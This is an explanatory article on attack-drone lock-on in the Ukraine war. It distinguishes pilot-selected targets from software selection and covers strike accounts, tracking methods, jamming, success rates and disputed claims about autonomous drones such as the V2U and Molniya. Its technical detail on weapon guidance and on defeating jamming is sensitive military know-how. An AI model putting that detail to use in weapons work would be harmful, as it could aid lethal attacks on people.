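# Drone lock-on in the Ukraine war and the claim that it is autonomous killing

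## How a piloted drone strike works and why lock-on was added

Lock-on is a software function on many of the attack drones that Ukraine and Russia fly. The pilot marks an object on the video screen, and the drone follows it by camera and flies into it, even if the radio link to the pilot fails on the way. A person still chooses the target, and lock-on automates the approach to it. News reports and sellers often wrongly describe this as the drone choosing whom or what to kill.

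Some of the confusion comes from the word "targeting", which can mean picking a target or steering toward one. Charter97's *NYT* (2026), a Belarusian news site's retelling of a New York Times article, describes drones as "independently targeting and attacking a target" in the final stage. Its example, the Bumblebee drone, only continues an attack on a target it has already locked onto.

Most of these drones are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through the drone's own camera and often crashes into the target with explosives on board. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The study drew on dozens of interviews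 with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers. FPV drones are hard to fly because the pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, whereas a consumer drone like the DJI Mavic stabilises itself. Most FPV drones also depend on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone.

### The strike at Borysivka

*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*, a New York Times magazine article from December 2025, begins with a detailed account of a lock-on strike. The target was a set of abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, a tiny occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved in. Another Ukrainian pilot had already tried to hit the warehouses twice with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jamming (radio noise that breaks the link between drone and pilot) stopped both attacks.

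A pilot with the call sign Lipa and a navigator, Bober, from the 13th Khartia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, made the third attempt. They used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. From high over the village, one of its cameras showed the eastern side of a building. Bober checked the picture, then a digital map, and agreed it was the target. Lipa said, "Locked in," and flipped a switch.

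From then on, the software flew the drone. The two men lost their link to the Bumblebee during the descent, but it kept correcting its heading and speed toward the building until it hit an outside wall and exploded. A second drone streamed the impact. It remained unclear whether the explosion harmed any Russian soldiers. Lipa expected the Russian team to move elsewhere.

One hit after two failures is weak evidence that the Bumblebee is the better weapon, but the strike clearly shows the division of labour between people and software. Everything that made this building a target came before the switch: the signs of a drone team, the check against the map, and the agreement between pilot and navigator. If people had misread the signs, the software would have flown the drone into the wrong building.

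### Who performs each step

A strike has roughly six steps: searching an area, detecting an object, identifying it, selecting it, approaching it and hitting it. Target selection is the decision to attack that particular object. Engagement is carrying out the attack, which includes the approach and the hit. In real operations the steps overlap, and a pilot who recognises a tank may decide to attack it in the same second.-Separating the steps still helps to specify which of them a given piece of software has taken over.

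| Step | Full piloting | Lock-on | Automatic recognition with human approval | Autonomous selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person | Person | Person, software or both | Software, in an area that people chose |
| Detect | Person | Person | Software | Software |
| Identify | Person | Person | Software suggests, person checks | Software |
| Select | Person | Person | Person | Software |
| Approach | Person | Software | Software | Software |
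| Hit | Person | Software | Software | Software |

Full piloting and lock-on differ only in the last two rows. The VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, closely matches the lock-on column. The pilot flies to the area, searches for a target, confirms it by eye and then activates the lock. The drone then flies to the selected point without further input, although the pilot can still adjust its path slightly if the link holds.

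Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the same order of events on a pilot's screen. The link drops several times early in the recording. At 56 seconds, a status message shows that the drone is waiting for target confirmation. Six seconds later the lock is on, and the label has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The drone in this footage therefore began its attack after the confirmation step, not when the signal dropped.

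Automatic target recognition is software that finds objects in an image and labels them by type, such as "tank" or "person". It can detect targets and do much of the work of identifying them while leaving the decision to a person. The usual example is the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply trucks. In *American Hornet*, Shumlianskyi (2026) writes that the operator sees on-screen prompts about the type of each detected object and decides which one to engage. UNITED24 Media, relaying the German newspaper Bild, likewise described automatic highlighting followed by an operator's approval. The operator still decides whether to attack, but the software has some influence over the choice because a hurried operator may look only at what it has highlighted.

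The "select" row changes from a person to software only in the last column. A Russian drone that exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 reportedly belongs in that column. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), summarising the New York Times, reported that operators sent the drone toward a specific gas station and that software trained to recognise propane tanks picked the target in the final stretch. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and killed three people. People still chose the gas station, but they apparently let the software choose which object there to hit, a decision Lipa and Bober made themselves.

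Campaigners against autonomous weapons tend to draw the line at weapons that can select targets autonomously. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots Campaign, told The New York Times that such weapons would cross a moral line.

However, nobody can call off a locked-on drone once its link fails. With an ordinary FPV drone and a working link, the pilot can turn away at the last moment, for instance if a civilian walks into view. At Borysivka, neither man could have stopped the attack during the last part of the dive. They chose the target, but they based that choice on what they knew when Lipa flipped the switch.

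### Why pilots wanted it

Jamming is the main reason lock-on was added. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian electronic warfare officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the drone's signal to a song playing from a speaker. The crude way to jam it is to play something louder. A better way, if the song is by Eminem, is to play another rapper at the same speed, so that the listener can no longer tell the two voices apart.

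When a drone loses its signal, it either flies on or turns back to the last place where it had a stable signal, depending on its programming. Secret's unit exploits the drones that turn back by switching its jammer on and off, which can keep a Russian drone circling until it runs out of fuel. If an FPV drone is close to its target, the pilot usually loses control and the drone crashes.

Interviewees told CSIS that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 7 to 11 seconds to cross that distance, which is when an FPV pilot has the most correcting to do. If the pilot can lock on from outside the jammer's range, the drone no longer needs the link once it is inside. Shumlianskyi, relying partly on Russian examinations of wreckage, puts the Hornet's average lock-on distance at 300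 to 500 metres, which would be enough to defeat most vehicle-mounted jammers.

Lock-on does not help if jamming cuts the picture before the pilot has found a target, because there is nothing to mark. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in the summer of 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than near the targets, and that pilots had trouble keeping the connection after launch. The VGI-9 has a separate cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

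Signals also fail without enemy interference. Hills and buildings block radio waves, and more of them stand between the drone and its pilot as the drone descends, so a link that works well during the search can fail in the final dive. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, said the Hornet's Starlink satellite connection can also drop during sharp manoeuvres or a steep dive, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news item based on a Business Insider story. The lock then lets the drone finish the attack, and Zhluktenko stressed that the operator makes the final choice of target.

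Signal delay is another problem for pilots. CSIS lists delays of two to three seconds but does not show how common they are. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour travels 22 to 33 metres in that time, so the pilot would be steering at a place the truck has already left, and any correction would also arrive late. Software on the drone works directly from the camera, which avoids the round trip to the pilot.

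Moving targets are hard to hit even over a perfect link. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour is 300 metres behind a truck moving away at 50, the pilot has about 22 seconds to line up the hit. If they meet head-on from the same distance, the pilot has about 7. If the truck is crossing from the side, the pilot has to keep realigning the drone. Experienced pilots learn to do all this, but Ukraine is short of soldiers, and CSIS reports that people can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

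### How often ordinary strikes succeed

Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only about 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent. These figures come from interviews rather than flight records, and the study's summary gives a baseline of 10 to 20 percent. According to the study, a target could require eight or nine drones without automated guidance. This is consistent with the operators' estimates, since at a 12 percent success rate one hit takes about eight drones on average if attempts are independent.

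Jamming does not explain all of the failures. The interview figures do not separate lost links from pilot error, and soldiers on both sides also weld cages onto vehicles and string up nets, which lock-on does not help against. The gap between average and highly skilled pilots suggests that much of the problem is flying skill, which software for the final approach can partly replace.

Fiber-optic drones are the alternative to lock-on for getting past jamming. Like the wire-guided weapons armies have had for decades, they trail a thin cable that carries video and commands, so a jammer has no radio link to break. The Institute for the Study of War found that both Russia and Ukraine ran into trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to mass-producing fiber-optic drones instead. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 fiber-optic drones made up 70 percent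 of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, the force in which Lipa and Bober serve, up from about a fifth.

In the table above, a fiber-optic drone without added software belongs under full piloting because the pilot has video all the way to the target and can still turn the drone away. The cable also keeps hills from blocking the signal, but a fast truck is still as hard for a pilot with little practice to hit as it is with a radio-controlled drone.

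The popularity of cables makes it harder to say how common lock-on is. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly as software that flies the drone to an object the pilot has selected, and compares this to focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. But the New York Times reported at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. By August 2026, Zhluktenko was saying that a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones had target lock. These accounts may differ partly because they count different things, since a drone can have lock-on and still be flown to its target manually.

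## How lock-on holds a chosen target, and where it fails

Lock-on works by comparing pictures. When the pilot flips the switch, the software stores the small patch of the video image under the cursor, which might contain a truck and a little of the road around it. For each new video frame, the software searches near the patch's last position for the area that most resembles the stored patch. It treats the best match as the target's new position, steers the drone toward it and updates the stored patch. This loop repeats many times a second until the drone hits something or loses the target.

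The tracker has to update the patch because the target's appearance changes. A truck looks four times as wide from 100 metres as from 400, so a patch stored at the start of the dive would soon match poorly. But updating also lets errors build up. If the match is slightly off-centre, the new patch contains more road and less truck, and the next match may be further off. Engineers call this drift, and over enough frames it can move the lock off the target altogether.

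### What the software compares

A standard textbook measure of resemblance is the sum of squared differences. A digital image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel, for instance from 0 for black to 255 for white. The software subtracts each pixel in a candidate area from the matching pixel in the stored patch, squares the result and adds everything up:

D = (T₁ − C₁)² + (T₂ − C₂)² + … + (Tₙ − Cₙ)²

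T is the stored patch, C is the candidate and n is the number of pixels. An exact copy scores zero, and the tracker picks the candidate with the lowest score.

Suppose the stored patch has only four pixels, with values of 200, 200, 50 and 50. A candidate with 190, 195, 60 and 55 scores 250, and one with 50, 50, 200 and 200 scores 90,000. The software steers toward the first because a lower score means a closer match. It compares only pixel values, not whether they show a truck, a soldier or a bus. If the pilot marks a haystack by mistake, the software will steer the drone into it.

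Shadows also cause trouble. If the truck drives into shade that halves its brightness, the four pixels become 100, 100, 25 and 25, and the score jumps from zero to 21,250 even though the truck is the same. A common refinement, normalised cross-correlation, compares the pattern of light and dark instead of the raw brightness, which cancels out an even shadow. A tree's shadow across half the truck would still change the pattern. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software, according to CSIS, so outsiders can't easily tell which measure a particular product uses.

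A drone that loses its link can also reach a target without any visual tracking. In early 2024 the Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko posted videos of drones that he said could hit targets "almost independently". The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* called the claims a bit overblown. The targets were a stationary tank and a parked car, and an autopilot holding its last course could have hit either, so footage of a moving target is better evidence of a lock.

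### Holding on to an object instead of its pixels

Newer modules add neural networks, programs that learn to recognise things from many example images. In *Robot war is delayed*, an article by Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko based on interviews with Ukrainian manufacturers and soldiers, the VGI-9's developers say their software first cleans up the camera image and picks out contours. A neural network then recognises objects, patterns and motion, and the software steers the drone.

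Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes the rival TFL-1, told The Kyiv Independent that his software can recognise a target as it passes through shadows or behind a line of trees. A tracker locked onto a set of pixels would tend to lose the target there. In the TFL-1, one algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

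A more ambitious method is re-identification, in which the software tries to recognise the same object after something has hidden it. *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a paper from FLIR, which sells this kind of software, proposes combining texture, shape and heat to do this. FLIR says modules costing $100 or less typically rely on basic contrast tracking, which obstacles and clutter easily disrupt, but it has a commercial interest in that comparison. The TFL-1 appears to be an exception because it uses neural networks and costs less than $100.

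This kind of recognition helps the drone keep a target that a person has already chosen, but it does little to check whether the choice was right. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told The Kyiv Independent that software trained on footage from Ukraine's mostly cheap analog cameras can tell a tank from a human. But she said nobody had worked out how to distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

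### Three products in use

The VGI-9 requires a PIN before each mission, so that Russian soldiers who capture a drone cannot use its targeting function. An enlarged view in the corner of the screen helps the pilot identify targets while searching. While the link lasts, pilots make small corrections with the right control stick, for instance to aim at the thinner armour on a tank. Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko report that the version on drones from the Ukrainian manufacturer General Cherry also lets the pilot return quickly to manual control, which would make it possible to break off an attack.

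The VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, according to CSIS, but it cannot guarantee a hit on a particular part of the vehicle. Public figures for its price, range and deliveries are hard to find. Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko estimate that machine vision in general adds only a few percent to the cost of a drone.

The TFL-1 is a camera and a small computer board that fit where an FPV drone's front camera normally goes. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the zoomed part of the image and flipped one switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flying. According to Velhan's summary of Le Monde's reporting, *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, the software handles the last 400 to 500 metres, the module costs $50 to $100, and around 20 brigades were using it.

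*Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the TFL-1 cost about $50 on Brave1 Marketplace, a Ukrainian site for buying military technology. A complete ten-inch FPV drone with the module built in costs $448, according to United24 Media. United24 Media describes the system as fire-and-forget, meaning that the pilot does not have to steer after the lock. This description leaves open whether a pilot who still has a link can call off the attack.

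The clearest public account of a pilot overriding a lock concerns Underdog, a module from NORDA Dynamics, which the physicist Nazar Bigun co-founded in 2024. In the summer of 2025, The New York Times watched a test in western Ukraine. A driver took a black S.U.V. along farm fields while a test pilot, Janusz, followed it with an unarmed drone.

Janusz put a square cursor over the car from less than a mile away and selected "pixel lock". The word "ENGAGE" appeared in a red banner and he lifted his hands from the controller. The drone dived from about 65 metres and had almost reached the windshield when Janusz took back control and turned it away. He then repeated the attack from more than 150 metres up. Over the next half hour, the driver could not escape the drone by turning.

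This was good evidence that Underdog could follow a moving car and that the pilot could abort over a working link. The conditions were easy, though. The car was slow and alone, it stayed in the drone's view throughout, and the test took place in daylight with no branches or power lines in the way. At one point Janusz turned the drone around, the cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, and he could briefly have locked onto it.

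Early versions of Underdog could fly the last 400 metres of an attack, and by the summer of 2025 the fifth version could fly the last 2,000. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units by the end of that year, though this figure does not show how many attacks pilots have flown with them. For comparison, CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones. Underdog's price, like the VGI-9's, is hard to find.

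### From the decision to the impact

A longer lock range also means more time between the pilot's decision and the impact. The table is based on a drone flying at a constant 100 kilometres an hour toward a stationary target, and a person nearby walking at 5 kilometres an hour. The table includes Last Mile, a module from the Ukrainian company TAF Drones. According to figures relayed by United24 Media, Last Mile can lock on from up to 500 metres away but can capture moving targets only from 150 metres.

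| Distance at lock | Example | Time to impact | Distance a person walks meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | Last Mile, moving target | 5 seconds | 8 m |
| 400 m | Early Underdog, TFL-1 | 14 seconds | 20 m |
| 500 m | Last Mile, TFL-1 at its longest range | 18 seconds | 25 m |
| 2,000 m | Underdog in summer 2025 | 72 seconds | 100 m |

The time between lock-on and impact is even longer if the target is driving away. A drone that locks onto a truck 2,000 metres away needs two minutes to catch it if the truck is moving away at 40 kilometres an hour. In that time the truck could drive into a village, or soldiers could get out of it and surrender.

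The pilot may be able to intervene for much of that time. If a jammer covers only the last 300 metres before a stationary target, a pilot who locks on from 2,000 metres can watch and override the drone for about 61 seconds, then loses control for the last 11. If a hill cuts the link early in the descent, the drone may fly for most of the 72 seconds with no one able to stop it.

The pilot also sees less at long range. With a camera that has a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a truck seven metres long covers about 17 pixels at 400 metres and only three at 2,000. A lens with a narrower field of view would help, but electronic zoom only enlarges the same few pixels. One drone manufacturer told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that FPV cameras were not good enough to recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS gives a much more optimistic range for automatic recognition in combat,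 averaging 1 kilometre and reaching up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. If the manufacturer is right about typical cameras, a pilot who locks on from 2,000 metres will often need to have identified the target some other way, such as from a surveillance drone's video.

### How often locked-on drones hit

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. Azhnyuk cited a similar rise, from 20 to 80 percent, in preliminary results from one brigade that used his products. At a 75 percent success rate, one hit would take about 1.3 drones on average, which fits CSIS's estimate of one or two drones per target.

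A hit in these figures may not mean that the target was destroyed. Operators told CSIS that current systems work within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench but may miss its most vulnerable point.

Velhan reports results for the TFL-1 from both tests and combat. All of the first 10 test launches hit their targets, but a pilot with the call sign Jazz said that roughly half of the 412th Nemesis Brigade's first 20 combat strikes with the module succeeded. With so few strikes, 10 hits would be consistent with a true success rate of about 27 to 73 percent, assuming the strikes were independent. A rate of roughly half is better than the usual figures for ordinary FPV drones, but the true rate is probably below 80 percent, although the brigade was new to the module and may have attacked harder targets than other units.

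Other people who worked with lock-on were less impressed. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing machine vision, the manufacturer who complained about the cameras called the technology "raw" and said it gave almost everyone mediocre results. He thought it worked normally on long-range fixed-wing drones. On quadcopters, he said, pilots often struggled even to get close enough to lock on, and the software handled moving targets poorly. Technicians working with AI-enhanced weapons told The New York Times in 2025 that these tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

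A Ukrainian drone operator told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that machine vision was weak against jamming but useful when hills or distance cut the link, and that the chances of a hit would be much lower without it. The VGI-9's developers blamed the technology's poor reputation on competitors. They said that more than 40 Ukrainian teams were building guidance systems and that many of them rushed unfinished products to the military.

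Some of the disagreement may come from whether people count hits per lock or per launch, since some drones lose their link before the pilot can lock on. If half of all drones fail this way and 80 percent of the rest hit, the success rate is 80 percent per lock but only 40 percent per launch. It is unclear which of these rates the published figures are. Units may also save their better drones for their better pilots, which would raise the success rate regardless of the software.

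More recent figures also come mainly from sellers. Smith reports that two companies claimed in April 2026 that a new drone with the TFL-1 was two to four times more effective. From 20 percent, that would mean 40 to 80 percent, which puts Azhnyuk's brigade at the very top of the range. In June 2026, the president of the American company Shield AI told Aviation Week that munitions using its software hit at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts (*Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*). Those munitions are not FPV drones with a simple lock, so this figure is weak evidence about the VGI-9 or the TFL-1.

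Forecasts have also been optimistic. In September 2025, Azhnyuk expected most drones at the front to have systems similar to the TFL-1 within six to nine months. A year later, Ukraine's National Guard was using mostly fiber-optic drones, which need lock-on much less.

### When the lock breaks

The best-known tracking failure involves the Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from late January 2024 in which a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. The cause is unknown, but it could be drift, a sudden change in the image or a steering fault. This single incident involved early software, so it cannot show how often current drones fail this way.

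Weather can also disrupt camera guidance. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which a small attack drone without a live warhead used pictures from a reconnaissance drone to find a parked car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually found the car.

A tracker can fail even when the camera works, because some part of every frame will match the stored patch better than the rest, whether or not the target is still in view. Designers can have the software stop tracking when the best match is too poor. A simple system then loses its target, and the drone may crash or miss. More advanced systems can search for the target again. FLIR proposes software that could also break off an attack, reposition the drone and try once more.

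Software that searches again for a target it has lost makes the drone harder to shake off, but it could also make the drone hit the wrong target. For example, a pilot might lock onto a military truck just before the link fails and the truck drives under some trees. A similar truck then comes out on the other side while the first stays hidden. Because the two have nearly the same shape, colour and heat, the software matches the second truck to its record of the first. The drone hits a truck that no person selected, even though the pilot chose a target and the software was only supposed to follow it. This makes it harder to apply legal definitions that depend on who selected the target.

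## Which reports describe drones that choose their own targets

Many reports of drones choosing their own targets actually describe lock-on. The easiest way to sort the reports is by whether a person or software chose the particular object to attack. In lock-on, a pilot marks the object on a screen, so a person chose it even if software handled the rest of the flight. A drone chooses its own target when its software picks an object out of whatever the camera sees, even though people sent the drone to that area. Some reports don't include enough detail to tell which happened.

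### Lock-on reported as autonomy

In July 2024, The New York Times ran a story on Ukrainian drones under a headline about an age of killer robots. The story, which the NZ Herald reprinted, opens with Oleksii Babenko, chief executive of the drone company Vyriy, riding a motorcycle near Kyiv while one of the company's drones chases him. The drone flew itself only after it had locked on to Babenko, and his colleagues switched off the tracking before it could hit him. Later in the story, The New York Times reports that for now such drones "require a pilot to lock on to a target".

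The same story covers Saker, a Ukrainian company that adapted its software from a system for sorting fruit. By May 2024 Saker was mass-producing small circuit boards that let an FPV drone lock on to a target and crash into it. "You just have to be precise with what you're going to hit," its chief executive, Viktor, told the reporters, and the pilot has to provide that precision. Viktor also described a newer setup in which a reconnaissance drone identified targets with AI and then sent out attack drones, in one case hitting a target 40 kilometres away. It is unclear whether a person approved the targets before the drones attacked.

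The New York Times was more careful in its December 2025 magazine article, which begins at Borysivka. It reported that "no publicly known drone in the war automates all steps" of a combat mission, although some weapons could already identify targets without human involvement at the end of a flight. Charter97's retelling left out the quoted statement but kept the announcement of a new era of AI weapons.

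Some headlines also make a decision about timing sound like a decision about targets. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* retells a 2025 Wall Street Journal report about three drones that flew toward a Russian position and decided together when to strike. Choosing when to strike is a step toward autonomy, but the drones were already flying toward that position when they made the choice.

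The UB60D, a Ukrainian FPV drone, is harder to classify. In *Ukraine's New UB60D Drone Can Lock Onto Targets Without Pilot Input*, Khomenko describes a module for "automatic target acquisition and tracking" and an April 2026 demonstration against a moving ground robot. The text below the headline does not explain whether the pilot or the software picks the target. "Acquisition" could mean that the software finds a target by itself or that it locks onto one the pilot has marked. The second is probably what Khomenko means, because the manufacturer, Ukrainian Armor, was also working that month with the makers of the TFL-1, which needs a pilot to mark the target. However, Khomenko does not name the module in the UB60D.

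### Where the confusion comes from

Some of the confusion comes from Ukrainian weapons circles, which often use "AI" and "autonomy" interchangeably, according to the Kyiv Independent. Official figures for AI also include products that don't choose targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 AI and computer vision systems in use for strikes. It also lists 46 AI products on the state's online marketplace, including target recognition, terminal guidance and optical stabilisation, which only steadies the picture.

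Drone sellers have a reason to keep the terms vague. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The Kyiv Independent she suspected that marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in drones. "War's also a business," she said, and having an AI system "sounds really cool and sexy".

Videos can mislead too. In one clip of Saker's technology, a box in the middle of the pilot's view suddenly zooms in on a tank, and the drone then attacks by itself. The viewer can't see the pilot's decision to attack the tank.

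People easily misread the phrase "no human in the loop". It can be true of the last seconds of a flight, after the drone has lost its link to the operator, even if a person approved the attack.

### From recognising a target to choosing it

Automatic target recognition is the technology that would let a drone choose its own targets. The Kyiv Independent reports that much of Ukraine's visual AI builds on free software such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). Developers train a neural network on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. The network then draws its own boxes on new video frames, giving each a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.87". The software ignores any box that scores below a threshold set by the developers.

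If the software draws the remaining boxes on the pilot's screen and waits, the pilot selects the target, but if it steers the drone at the highest-scoring box, the software does. The change from one to the other can be very small. The 2024 New York Times story describes Ukrainian gun turrets whose software draws boxes around people, so the shooter only has to pull the trigger. The makers said they did not let the gun fire without a human pressing a button, but that it would be easy to build one that could.

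The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons published in November, argues that a cheap computer the size of a credit card is enough for drone lock-on, while a stronger one, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can also detect and classify targets. Removing the operator's approval then takes one more step but no new hardware.

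This makes wreckage hard to interpret. Finding a Jetson Orin shows that a drone could have run recognition software, but not that it attacked what it recognised. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, the country's military intelligence service, found one in Russia's new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, and its *War&Sanctions* (2026) states only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports the same modules in several types of strike weapon, so the number of modules found is a poor measure of how many weapons choose their own targets.

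If a drone has no antenna, no pilot could have marked a target during the flight. But a drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, and people chose its target before launch. The best evidence that a drone chooses its own targets would be its software, with the list of objects to attack.

The main claims of machine selection rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Case | What people reportedly chose | What software reportedly chose | Main evidence |
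|---|---|---|---|
| "Terminator mode" test, 2024 | An area near the front | Anything it saw there | The manufacturer's account |
| X-Drone | A type of target | The particular object | The founder's account |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Not public | The target | A former minister's account |
| V2U, from 2025 | A planned mission | Vehicles and other objects | Intelligence claims, wreckage and observed flights |
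| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A particular gas station | An object there, probably a propane tank | Wreckage and code examined by Ukrainian experts |

### Claims from makers and officials

The most extreme claim comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, and is the basis of New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Kokhanovskyi said that in a 2024 trial, drones in "Terminator mode" flew to the front with no video feed or other link. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as telling New Scientist, "Everything it sees will be killed." He also said his company had not repeated the trial.

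If this account is accurate, people chose an area and software chose which soldiers to kill. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly treats the account as unconfirmed. The drones sent no video, so establishing what they hit would have required another source.

Accounts of the software also differ. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* quotes Roman Svitan, a flight instructor, as saying that the Terminator software switches on when a drone loses its link. Kokhanovskyi described drones that had no link at all. Despite its headline, the article relies on his two-year-old test and says the technology is not yet widely used.

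In October 2023, New Scientist reported, also relying on a company's claim, that Saker's Scout drones might already be killing without human oversight. Its 2026 headline included the words "for the first time", which suggests that the magazine did not consider the earlier case established.

X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, has made a narrower claim. Its founder told The New York Times for the December 2025 article that the company had trained software to search for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it with no pilot at the controls. At a depot with a dozen tanks, such a drone might choose one itself, or its operators might choose before launch by loading pictures of a particular tank. The founder's description fits both possibilities, and the article does not link the software to a specific strike.

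Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, reports that Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the country had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on occupied Crimea. Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he also championed robotic warfare and said he might work for a company developing this weapon.

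### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a Jetson Orin computer on a Chinese circuit board. Ukrainian military intelligence claimed in June 2025 that the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Cranny-Evans pointed out the same month in *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) that an operator could also guide the drone to a target remotely, and that nobody outside Russia knew what its software had been trained to attack.

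Later wreckage made the claim more plausible. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks. Those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system, so no operator could have chosen their targets in flight. The drones reportedly run YOLOv5. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. She had said early in 2025, in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that killer robots were not on the battlefield in Ukraine, at least not yet.

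Bondar's most striking example is from May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She takes this as evidence that the drones chose their targets. But the V2Us recovered during the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group.

How the V2U recognises objects is also unclear. Bondar writes that it picks out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", but YOLOv5 normally classifies objects by type. The difference matters because a drone that attacks anything with the right shape and movement is more likely to hit a bus than one trained to recognise particular military vehicles.

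### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is the gas station strike of July 6, 2026, which used a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. Bondar reports that all mass-produced Molniyas carry basic lock-on software, so identifying the model is not enough to establish who chose the target. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone.

Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that the drones in Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. Russia had not encrypted the computer from the gas station attack. Ukrainian officials said it contained terrain images that helped the drone stay on course, and code showing which types of target it was trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. Three days after the attack, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t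 be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that Ukraine had shot down a Molniya of this kind, without an antenna, which it called the first confirmed interception.

This is much stronger evidence than finding a computer chip, but most of it still depends on Ukrainian officials. Journalists from The New York Times saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed from the photographs were Jetson Orins. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site that summarised the article, points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone crashed into a wall before reaching the gas station, so the claim that its target was the propane tank is an inference from its code.

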